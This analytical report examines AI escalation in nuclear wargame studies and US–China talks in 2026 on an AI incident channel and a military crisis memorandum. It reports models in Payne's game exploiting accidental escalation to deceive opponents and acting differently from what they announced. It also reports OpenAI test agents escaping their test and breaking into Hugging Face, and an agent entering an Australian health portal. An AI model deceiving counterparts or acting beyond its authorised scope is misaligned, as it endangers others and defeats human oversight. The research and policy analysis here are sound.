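The 95% figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline.

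A turn went through these steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the next turn. The announcements therefore worked more like a record that each side could check afterwards than like a hotline.

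At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% a side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war, though according to some footnotes GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. After an action at the nuclear level, such as a threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

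The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. The rate was 72 to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 50% for Gemini. Claude's announcements were much less reliable at higher levels of conflict, which is more worrying than the average for anyone who has to rely on messages in a crisis. At low levels, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, around the point where tactical nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, and above that in 60%.

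Payne also built accidents into the game. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The game told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the resulting action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

This resembles the case of the uncrewed boat that turns towards a frigate without an order, except that here the owner knows at once what went wrong. The models did not always find a reason to correct the misunderstanding. In one passage, Claude reasoned that its accident, which the opponent took for a deliberate act, might provide cover for a real nuclear threat. In another, Gemini observed that its accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that reputation to keep its gains. A human government might reason the same way, so a working telephone line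 does not guarantee an honest explanation.

One of the two GPT-5.2 cases shows how badly the record can mislead. On turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and, according to the main text, chose that action, but the accident turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2's announcement matched its decision, but from Gemini's side its action was far worse than what it had announced.

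There are good reasons not to read the 95% as a forecast. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every point. The time limits were also part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. This matters because GPT-5.2's typical peak level of escalation rose from a nuclear alert or show of force in the open-ended games to a threat of strategic attack or worse in the games with a deadline.

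The scoring also rewarded aggression. On each turn, the side that acted at the higher level gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough won outright. Payne finds it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" that no model ever made a concession. The scoring rule explains why GPT-5.2 lost when it was restrained. It may also partly explain why the models, which could see the territory change hands, did not try concessions.

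### The same model in different tests

Three other publications followed in August and September 2026, and together they make it hard to generalize about any model's tendency to use nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked each of nine models to advise Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a ten-round contest with Beta. A launch wins at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. The instructions do not mention civilians or morality, and they say that Alpha's leaders expect to win. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

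Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, took the opposite approach and asked many short questions. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises. In the crisis scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the scenario, and asked each of eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

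GPT-5.2 took part in both of these studies and in Payne's.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Tactical use in 17% of its games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state until time runs out | Tactical use in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Make one last move, where a launch guarantees victory | All runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

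The rows measure different things, but that doesn't explain a range as wide as under 2% to 100%. GPT-5.2 generally used nuclear weapons when a launch could win the game or avert defeat, but almost never did when it had to choose a sensible course in a described crisis with no reward for winning.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute into a crisis and let the AI models playing them set their own aims. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the states again found a way out of the crisis. In a third version, they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis ended in nuclear strikes.

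League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. They suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives. Two analysts they cite, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame the texts that models learn from, which are full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson's game also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, and this might have mattered too. They propose a few hundred runs with one model in one scenario, varying the objectives and the form of the moves separately. The experiment would require few resources and would do much to show whether either factor affects escalation.

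Objectives do not fully explain the differences, because models given the same task behave differently. In Touchent's English-language runs, Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when Alpha was losing, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 launched every time. The language of the prompt made a large difference for models that launched less consistently. When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese but not Chinese, which would be the obvious next test for a US–China crisis.

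Armed forces routinely give their units objectives such as "hold this line" or "do not let that ship pass", which are much more like the third version of League and Dawson's game than the first two. Their explanation therefore offers little reassurance, even though people choose the objectives.

### Unsteady advice

Jensen and colleagues' study is the most useful of these for judging decision-support systems because its setup is closest to a staff officer asking for options. The models it tested nearly always avoided nuclear use, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22% of their answers on crises, depending on the model. Such a recommendation could reach the other side as an unusual alert or a sharply worded warning.

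The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, with only the order of the options changed, they gave the same answer all five times in just 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42%. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might have produced very different advice.

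The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. The rate for China was close to that for the United Kingdom. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

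The study did not compare the models with human experts. League and Dawson liken repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak many times with a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. The study's hundreds of thousands of answers likewise measure these eight models precisely, but they do not show whether experts would have advised better. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies developing military decision systems for the US government, although the findings are not favorable to such systems.

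The menu of answers also leaves out options a sensible adviser might recommend first, such as sending the other side a private message or asking for more information. In a small extra trial, the team added "none of the above" as an option, and the eight models chose it in 12 of their 64 answers on crises. Payne's models could make announcements but could not ask a question and wait for the answer. These experiments therefore reveal little about whether an AI would advise a commander to call the other side in a crisis.

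### Agents that left their test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the agents got out of the test and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. If Hugging Face had called OpenAI on 16 July to ask whether it was involved, an official could have honestly but wrongly said no.

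A government in that position would deny everything in good faith and then have to retract the denial days later. By then, the other side might have good reason to distrust whatever that government said next.

The case shows that agents can go beyond their instructions and reach real systems, and that their owner may be slow to notice. But these agents did not belong to a military, and OpenAI could publish what happened. A military that found its own program inside a rival's network would have to choose between explaining the intrusion and keeping the tool secret, and would probably take longer to say anything.

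### Which signals are plausible now

Of the four kinds of AI-generated signal, autonomous cyber action has the most direct evidence behind it. In the July attack, agents broke into another organisation's systems without an order and without their owner's knowledge. Nobody has shown that either military runs agents with comparable freedom against the other's networks, but the attack shows that a program can get that far without an order.

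A misleading warning or recommendation from a decision-support system is also plausible. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense tested five language models in 2023 for planning in a simulated conflict. Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel on the team, said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". The Pentagon's Project Maven already used AI to analyse drone imagery and identify possible targets. Elbaum and Panter write that by 2025 American national security customers had begun to use business versions of ordinary chatbots, and developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for contingencies and compare courses of action.

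The United States and China are among seven nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model can still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. A Chinese headquarters that relied on a Chinese model would face a similar risk. In the Jensen study, the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM recommended nuclear options most often and were the least consistent on crisis questions. ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended nuclear options least often, so the choice of model would matter more than its country of origin.

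Ordinary navigation software can steer an uncrewed boat the wrong way, even without a language model. Of these studies, only RAND's game included autonomous forces and reported how their speed affected a conflict. Later experiments have mostly tested what a model advises or decides at the level of a government, so they provide little evidence about what a patrol boat will do after it loses its communications link.

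Forged statements have already been used in war, including a fake video of Zelenskyy in 2022. None of these games tested whether a forgery could start a crisis between two governments that could telephone each other. An organiser could easily test this with human players by giving one team a fake order in the voice of the other side's defence minister and seeing whether anyone called to check.

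## 2024 to 2026: AI talks, the AI incident channel and the military memorandum

American and Chinese officials began formal talks on AI in 2024 and have kept them separate from their talks on military crises. By the autumn of 2026, economic officials were running the AI talks, while defence officials and military officers ran the military ones. These talks led the two governments to agree, at the Washington summit that September, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to finish a memorandum on military crisis communication.

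### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

At their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, Presidents Biden and Xi restored military contacts and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

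The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the firmest commitment the two governments have made about AI in war, because both acknowledge it. Chinese state television was still repeating it in October 2026. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to what an uncrewed boat does on patrol.

The AI talks then lapsed. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the planned talks as the first under the Trump administration.

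Preparatory talks had taken place when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. His stated worry, that outsiders would get hold of a powerful model, is a different problem from a navy losing control of its own boat. He thought Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead in AI.

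### The AI talks move to the trade officials

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him comparing AI with "any cross-border activity" in which the two leading powers gain from more transparency. Xinhua's much less detailed account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), reported that the two teams had discussed AI but did not mention a notification mechanism.

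On 24 September China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, but the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier. The ministry expected follow-up work to continue under the same mechanism.

The forum has some advantages. Bessent and He were already meeting regularly for economic talks, of which New York was the eighth round, and both have direct access to their presidents. But neither commands any forces or would normally know what a naval unit is doing. The AI talks also now share a forum with talks on tariffs and export controls, so a trade dispute could interrupt them.

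They have survived one such dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI. However, that dispute was milder than the 2025 trade war, and in September the two leaders extended the current tariff truce by only two months.

### The September texts compared

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, and China's State Council published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and they match almost word for word.

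| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
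| Channel | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

Officials on the two sides evidently worked from a common draft. The different prepositions matter little. They mean only that a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. In the American text, the dialogue already exists, but the two countries have only agreed to establish the channel. Neither passage mentions armed forces.

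The two names for AI could cause more trouble. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. On 29 September Trump signed an order making "super intelligence" the US government's official term.

Many people in the field use "super intelligence" more narrowly, to mean a machine far more capable than any human. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in a 22 November essay that asked how people could keep control of a system "1000x smarter" than themselves. An official who understood "SI incident" in Wang's sense would not report a fault in a patrol boat's navigation software, but might do so under Washington's broader meaning. Neither government has published a definition, so the Chinese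 text, which uses only the term "AI", is the better guide to how much the channel could cover.

### Which incidents the channel is for

Bessent has described the incidents several times in slightly different terms. Before the summit he mentioned uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In New York he spoke of incidents that could affect national security. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) specifies that he meant incidents involving each country's own models.

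Together, these remarks point to the large general-purpose models that AI companies build, and to what those models might do on other people's computers. Of the four kinds of AI-generated signal, an autonomous cyber action fits best. Specialists describe similar cases in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American state broadcaster VOA. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

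Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, is the only one of the three who discusses military systems. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command and control. "National security" could cover that case and one in which an uncrewed boat suddenly attacks a frigate, but Bessent has not said that he meant either.

A channel for incidents involving AI models also depends on companies reporting them to their governments. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. According to CCTV, OpenAI did not notice until August 2026 that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health portal in June, and it did not tell Australia until 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned Beijing in June or July, because OpenAI itself did not know. Armed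 forces would not have to wait for a company to report, but they would have stronger reasons to keep an incident secret.

### What the governments have not published

The channel has no published rules. Arab48 noted in September that the White House had not specified how the channel would operate, which agencies would run it or what would trigger its use. The Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg found the same gaps in *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026). Bessent's remarks in November did not provide these details. The Defense Telephone Link has many faults, but its crisis procedure is public, so anyone can see where it might fail.

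| | Defense Telephone Link | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | A military crisis, or routine business | "Serious" incidents; no published threshold |
| Contact points | Defence ministries; either side may propose any official the other accepts | None published |
| Time allowed for a reply | 24 hours | None published |
| Form | Encrypted voice or video | None published |
| Military participation | Yes | None announced |
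| Review of refused calls | Yearly | None published |

The best evidence of who is in charge on the American side is Bessent's statement to a congressional committee that he was "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng led the New York talks and the commerce ministry reported on them. Neither man's staff would necessarily be the ones to answer an alert at night. That job could go to a technical institute or a duty officer in another ministry.

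The lack of a reporting threshold matters as much as the lack of a telephone number. If the threshold is low, officials will receive many reports of minor faults and may stop reading them closely. A high threshold requires someone to judge an incident serious before reporting it, which may not be possible in the first hour. It is also unclear whether "incident" includes near misses, such as a false warning that officers caught before anyone acted on it.

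Bessent, who is supposed to make the exchange work, is also openly suspicious of the Chinese side. He told the same committee that Chinese developers "steal" from American models by training on their output. In November he called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. If Beijing sent an alert about a Chinese model inside an American network, his staff would have to decide whether to treat it as a warning or an excuse.

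### Whether the channel is working

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, an American institute, said on CCTV in early October that he understood the channel was already running. Bessent's later account contradicts this. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. His remarks, which the US Treasury released the next day, included no start date.

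Bessent's account is the stronger evidence because he runs the talks and spoke five weeks after Rudd. Rudd may have heard that officials had exchanged names and numbers, which would be a channel of sorts. As of early December, there was no known announcement that the channel had opened.

Some headlines compared the plan to the Cold War hotline. The Americans and Soviets signed the hotline memorandum in June 1963 and had the line working in August. They moved faster than the US and China partly because they already knew which places and users to connect. An AI channel could begin as an email address and a duty roster, which a few officials could set up in a week. Agreeing on what each side must report is harder, and the two governments have shown no sign that they have done so.

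It is also unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, but neither government is known to have reported a separate session of officials or specialists. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, held a session without announcing it, or missed the date.

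Observers differ on how much to expect. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that a notification mechanism sets a precedent that other countries may follow. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI harder.

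### Shenzhen and "major military actions"

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

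The Chinese account is weaker in two ways. Xinhua, whose report appears in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), wrote that Xi told Trump the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not present this as something the two leaders had agreed, and the statement does not mention the military.

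Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both accounts and quotes Xinhua's reference to "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the English translations alone do not show whether Xi meant malfunctions, attacks or both.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. An obvious place for it was the short declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, when the three met the same day. The White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the Chinese text, the leaders reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue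 on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI or repeat the Lima commitment.

Bessent was part of the American delegation and had little reason to invent the exchange, so the presidents probably did say something of the kind to each other. But the remark was made in a private meeting and is known only from one side's television interview, which leaves a naval officer with no text to consult. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

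Bessent's sentence contains two different rules: people must be involved in "any" military decision that an AI system makes, and AI must not act alone in "major" ones. Later in the interview he gave only the narrower rule, that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". That rule would leave at least three questions open.

One question is which actions count as major. An invasion does, and so presumably does a missile strike on a base. A single boat that turns towards a frigate probably does not, although the frigate's captain may consider it major. The same goes for a program that enters a military network while tracing an intruder. The size of an action is often clear only from the response to it, and the actions most likely to cause inadvertent escalation are small ones that the other side interprets as the start of something larger.

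It is also unclear when the person has to be involved. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Czech news site Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Bessent used the word "launched". A person in the US Navy launches each uncrewed patrol boat, so a boat that goes wrong three hours later would still comply with that wording.

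The last is how much the person has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but is hardly an independent check on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that the Chinese military wants AI because it speeds up decisions.

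A case that CNN reported on 19 September shows how vague the word "involved" is. According to CCTV's account of the story, American forces patrolling the high seas prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer looked into the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot to help produce it, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

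People were involved throughout. An analyst used the report, commanders prepared the boarding, and an officer checking the evidence prevented it by asking where the information came from. Had he not asked, the boarding would have gone ahead because of a machine's mistake and still met the standard that Bessent described. A more useful rule would require someone to ask that question before any forcible action.

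A vague promise of human control could also make an AI accident harder to explain. If Chinese commanders believe that the United States keeps a person in every important military decision, they will be more inclined to take a threatening act as an order from Washington. If the Pentagon then says that software was responsible, it is either lying or admitting that it broke the understanding, so an American official might put off calling Chinese counterparts.

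The promise would still be worth having if it led either military to take machines out of dangerous decisions, though outsiders could not easily check whether it had. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing not to treat a prompt report of a malfunction as an admission of fault, but no such agreement is known.

### The military meetings of 2026

The two militaries met more often in 2026 than in most recent years, and their meetings followed the leaders' timetable fairly closely.

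| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 May | Hawaii | Working group under the 1998 maritime agreement |
| Late August or early September | Victoria, Canada | Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Yang Zhibin |
| 2–3 November | Washington | Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group |
| 18–20 November | Shanghai | Second working group and annual meeting under the maritime agreement |

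Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, met Yang, who heads the Chinese command responsible for the Taiwan area, around a conference of Asia-Pacific defence chiefs in Canada. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* dates their talks to August and calls them the first in person in two years. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, dates them to September. On 4 September, China's defence ministry described its delegation's visit as already over, so the talks could have taken place in August or the first days of September.

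Paparo's 2024 video call was with the southern commander, so he has now spoken to the commanders responsible for both places where an encounter is most likely to turn dangerous. He and Yang are acquainted, but that would not oblige Yang to take a call in a crisis.

The defence officials' crisis group met in Washington two months later. Cynthia "Xanthe" Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, from the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese side. The Pentagon said the two sides had agreed on the importance of practical steps to reduce risk and had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but it gave no details of any agreement. The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the meeting only on 13 November, ten days after it ended, and spoke more generally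 of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

Beijing counts this as the group's fourth meeting, and that is the number to use. UA.News calls it the first, which cannot be right because the group has existed since 2020. The mistake probably comes from a later line in the same article, which calls it the first such meeting since the September summit.

Experts cited in Kommersant say the group works at a fairly low level. Officials of this rank are well placed to draft a procedure or find out why a call went unanswered, but they could not decide what their government should say in a crisis.

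The Shanghai meeting began the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times reported that the Chinese navy presented the meeting in Shanghai as a way to carry out what the two leaders had agreed. Delegates settled the topics for the 2027 working group, but neither side is known to have published them. The working group is the easiest place for either navy to bring up the subject of uncrewed boats. The press accounts of the four meetings do not mention AI.

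### The crisis memorandum

The new military document is a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and crisis prevention. The idea must have come up before Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, because China's foreign ministry announced the plan the next day. Kommersant, however, reports that China proposed it in September after the visit. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026), published five days before the visit ended, cited sources who said the two sides were discussing better communication channels.

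Reports also differ on what the two sides agreed to do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report based on the Chinese readout, says at one point that they agreed to sign the memorandum. According to UA.News, the foreign ministry said they agreed to speed up and complete the preparations. The second version fits the later news better, because the two sides were still negotiating in mid-November.

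Washington was slowing the talks at the time. On 16 November, according to Kommersant, sources told the South China Morning Post that Beijing was keen on the agreement but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover. It is unclear from the report which of them wanted a broader document.

This reverses the usual roles, in which Washington asked for more crisis communication and Beijing held back. But a memorandum limited to communication would require China to give up little, especially if it were as voluntary as the 2014 documents. It would also support the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Xi has made the theme of his meetings with Trump. Given China's record, its eagerness to sign does not show that it will answer calls in the next crisis.

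American hesitation about scope is understandable for the same reason. A narrow memorandum might only restate the 2015 annex on crisis calls. Experts point out in Kommersant that existing arrangements such as the maritime agreement deal with collisions and similar incidents at sea or in the air, and do not suit a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. A broader memorandum could address that gap, but the broader it is, the more likely Beijing is to ask for political language on Taiwan, which some in Washington would refuse. This explanation of the quarrel is a guess, since none of the three has explained its position in public.

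No known published source shows that the two governments have signed the memorandum. It was unsigned on 16 November. Global Times reviewed the autumn's military contacts just after the Shenzhen summit and did not mention a signing, although a Chinese state-run newspaper would have had good reason to report one. The governments could have signed it between late November and early December.

There is also no evidence that the draft covers AI. The foreign ministry announced it separately from the AI channel, and none of the reports on the negotiations mentions autonomous systems, decision-support software or cyber tools. AI could be part of the American disagreement over scope, but no source has said so. A text about "crises" in general would allow for an incident caused by a machine, as the 2015 annex does, but would give officials no guidance on what to report or how to support their claims.

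### Where the two tracks meet

For now, the AI and military tracks are connected only through Trump and Xi, who discussed both subjects in September. Both promises came out of the same summit. Below the two leaders, Bessent and He deal with AI, and Karras and Wang Wei deal with military crises. No published document requires either pair to tell the other about an incident. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, read the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make the improvement in relations last beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy.

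The division between AI and military incidents works for clear cases, such as a commercial AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers or two military pilots flying too close to each other. But a malfunctioning uncrewed warship is both kinds of incident, so an official in Beijing could reasonably ask either the Treasury or the Pentagon about it, and each could assume the other was handling the question.

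Two plans from Shenzhen might eventually link the tracks. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, and they and Putin promised the dialogue on nuclear risks. Either could cover AI in military systems, but no details are public. At the three-way meeting, Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent crises and to communicate during them, but the declaration did not include that proposal.

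Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of the trade truce. Kommersant also reports talk of visits to China by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and by Paparo, whose visit would be the first by an American commander in the Pacific since 2015. Either visit could be an occasion to sign the memorandum if the agencies in Washington have agreed on what it should cover.

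## Two hypothetical incidents traced through the channels of late 2026

The two incidents below are invented, as are their times, distances and probabilities. The channels are real and are described as they stood in early December 2026. The delays come from past crises or published procedures.

### A drone over the South China Sea

At 14:10 Beijing time on a Tuesday, a Chinese drone is shadowing a US Navy patrol aircraft south of Hainan. Its software should keep it 20 km away. Technicians updated that software on Monday, and the new version treats a blank distance setting as zero, so the drone turns towards the aircraft, which is flying towards it. They approach each other at 250 metres a second, so the crew has 80 seconds before they meet.

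The crew spends the first minute calling the drone on the radio, and nobody answers. With 5 km left, the pilot turns away, but the drone follows the turn and hits the tail. The aircraft falls into the sea with nine people aboard.

No telephone line could have prevented this. Within 80 seconds, an American officer would have had to learn of the turn, reach whoever controls the drone and explain the danger through an interpreter, and the controller would then have had to send a command. A line could help only afterwards, while Washington was deciding whether to retaliate. That would be "preparedness" as Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* uses the word, meaning measures that reduce the consequences of an AI-powered military crisis once it has begun.

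Meanwhile, decision-support software at an American headquarters is combining reports. Three Chinese destroyers left port on Monday evening, and a coastal radar came on an hour before the collision, both in preparation for a routine exercise. The software adds the drone's turn to these reports and warns of a coordinated attack.

How much the warning is worth depends on a number that the software cannot supply. Say that it raises this alarm in 90% of real attacks and in 2% of harmless encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 is the start of an attack, the chance that this one is comes to

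(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%.

But a fatal collision is more likely than an ordinary encounter to be the start of an attack. If one in 20 such collisions were, there would be a 70% chance of an attack after the same alarm. The officers have to choose that starting figure themselves while nine people are missing, and talking to the Chinese side is one of the few things that could change it.

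The president will decide at one o'clock that afternoon in Washington, about 12 hours after the collision, whether to strike the drone's airfield. The record offers little hope of an answer by then:

- In 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond to the American ambassador, so an equally slow answer would arrive as the president was deciding.
- Under the crisis procedure for the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), the Chinese side has 24 hours to reply. It could accept a call half a day after the strike and still have followed the procedure.
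- The DTL call of October 2020 took four days to arrange, although both sides wanted it.
- Clinton and Jiang spoke about a week after the Belgrade bombing.
- A special meeting under the maritime agreement has no deadline, and neither government has published one for the AI incident channel.

Twelve hours is a short deadline, and in practice Washington would probably wait longer. After Belgrade, China suspended military contacts, as Freeman and McFarland record, but did not use force. The United States waited 11 days for its crew in 2001. However, neither government then had software warning of an attack. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* cautions that American leaders may misread delays in replies. Chinese officers who were only waiting for instructions from their leaders could seem to be stalling while the next part of an attack began.

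### What a Chinese general could say about the drone

The Americans know about the collision at once, while the drone's controllers see its signal vanish and may need an hour to work out what it hit. Only the Chinese can find the fault. The best person for the Americans to call is the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, who controls the forces in the area. Beijing could also call first, as it did in late December 2020 when it asked for a conversation with Milley. Fear of an American strike would give it a strong reason to do so again.

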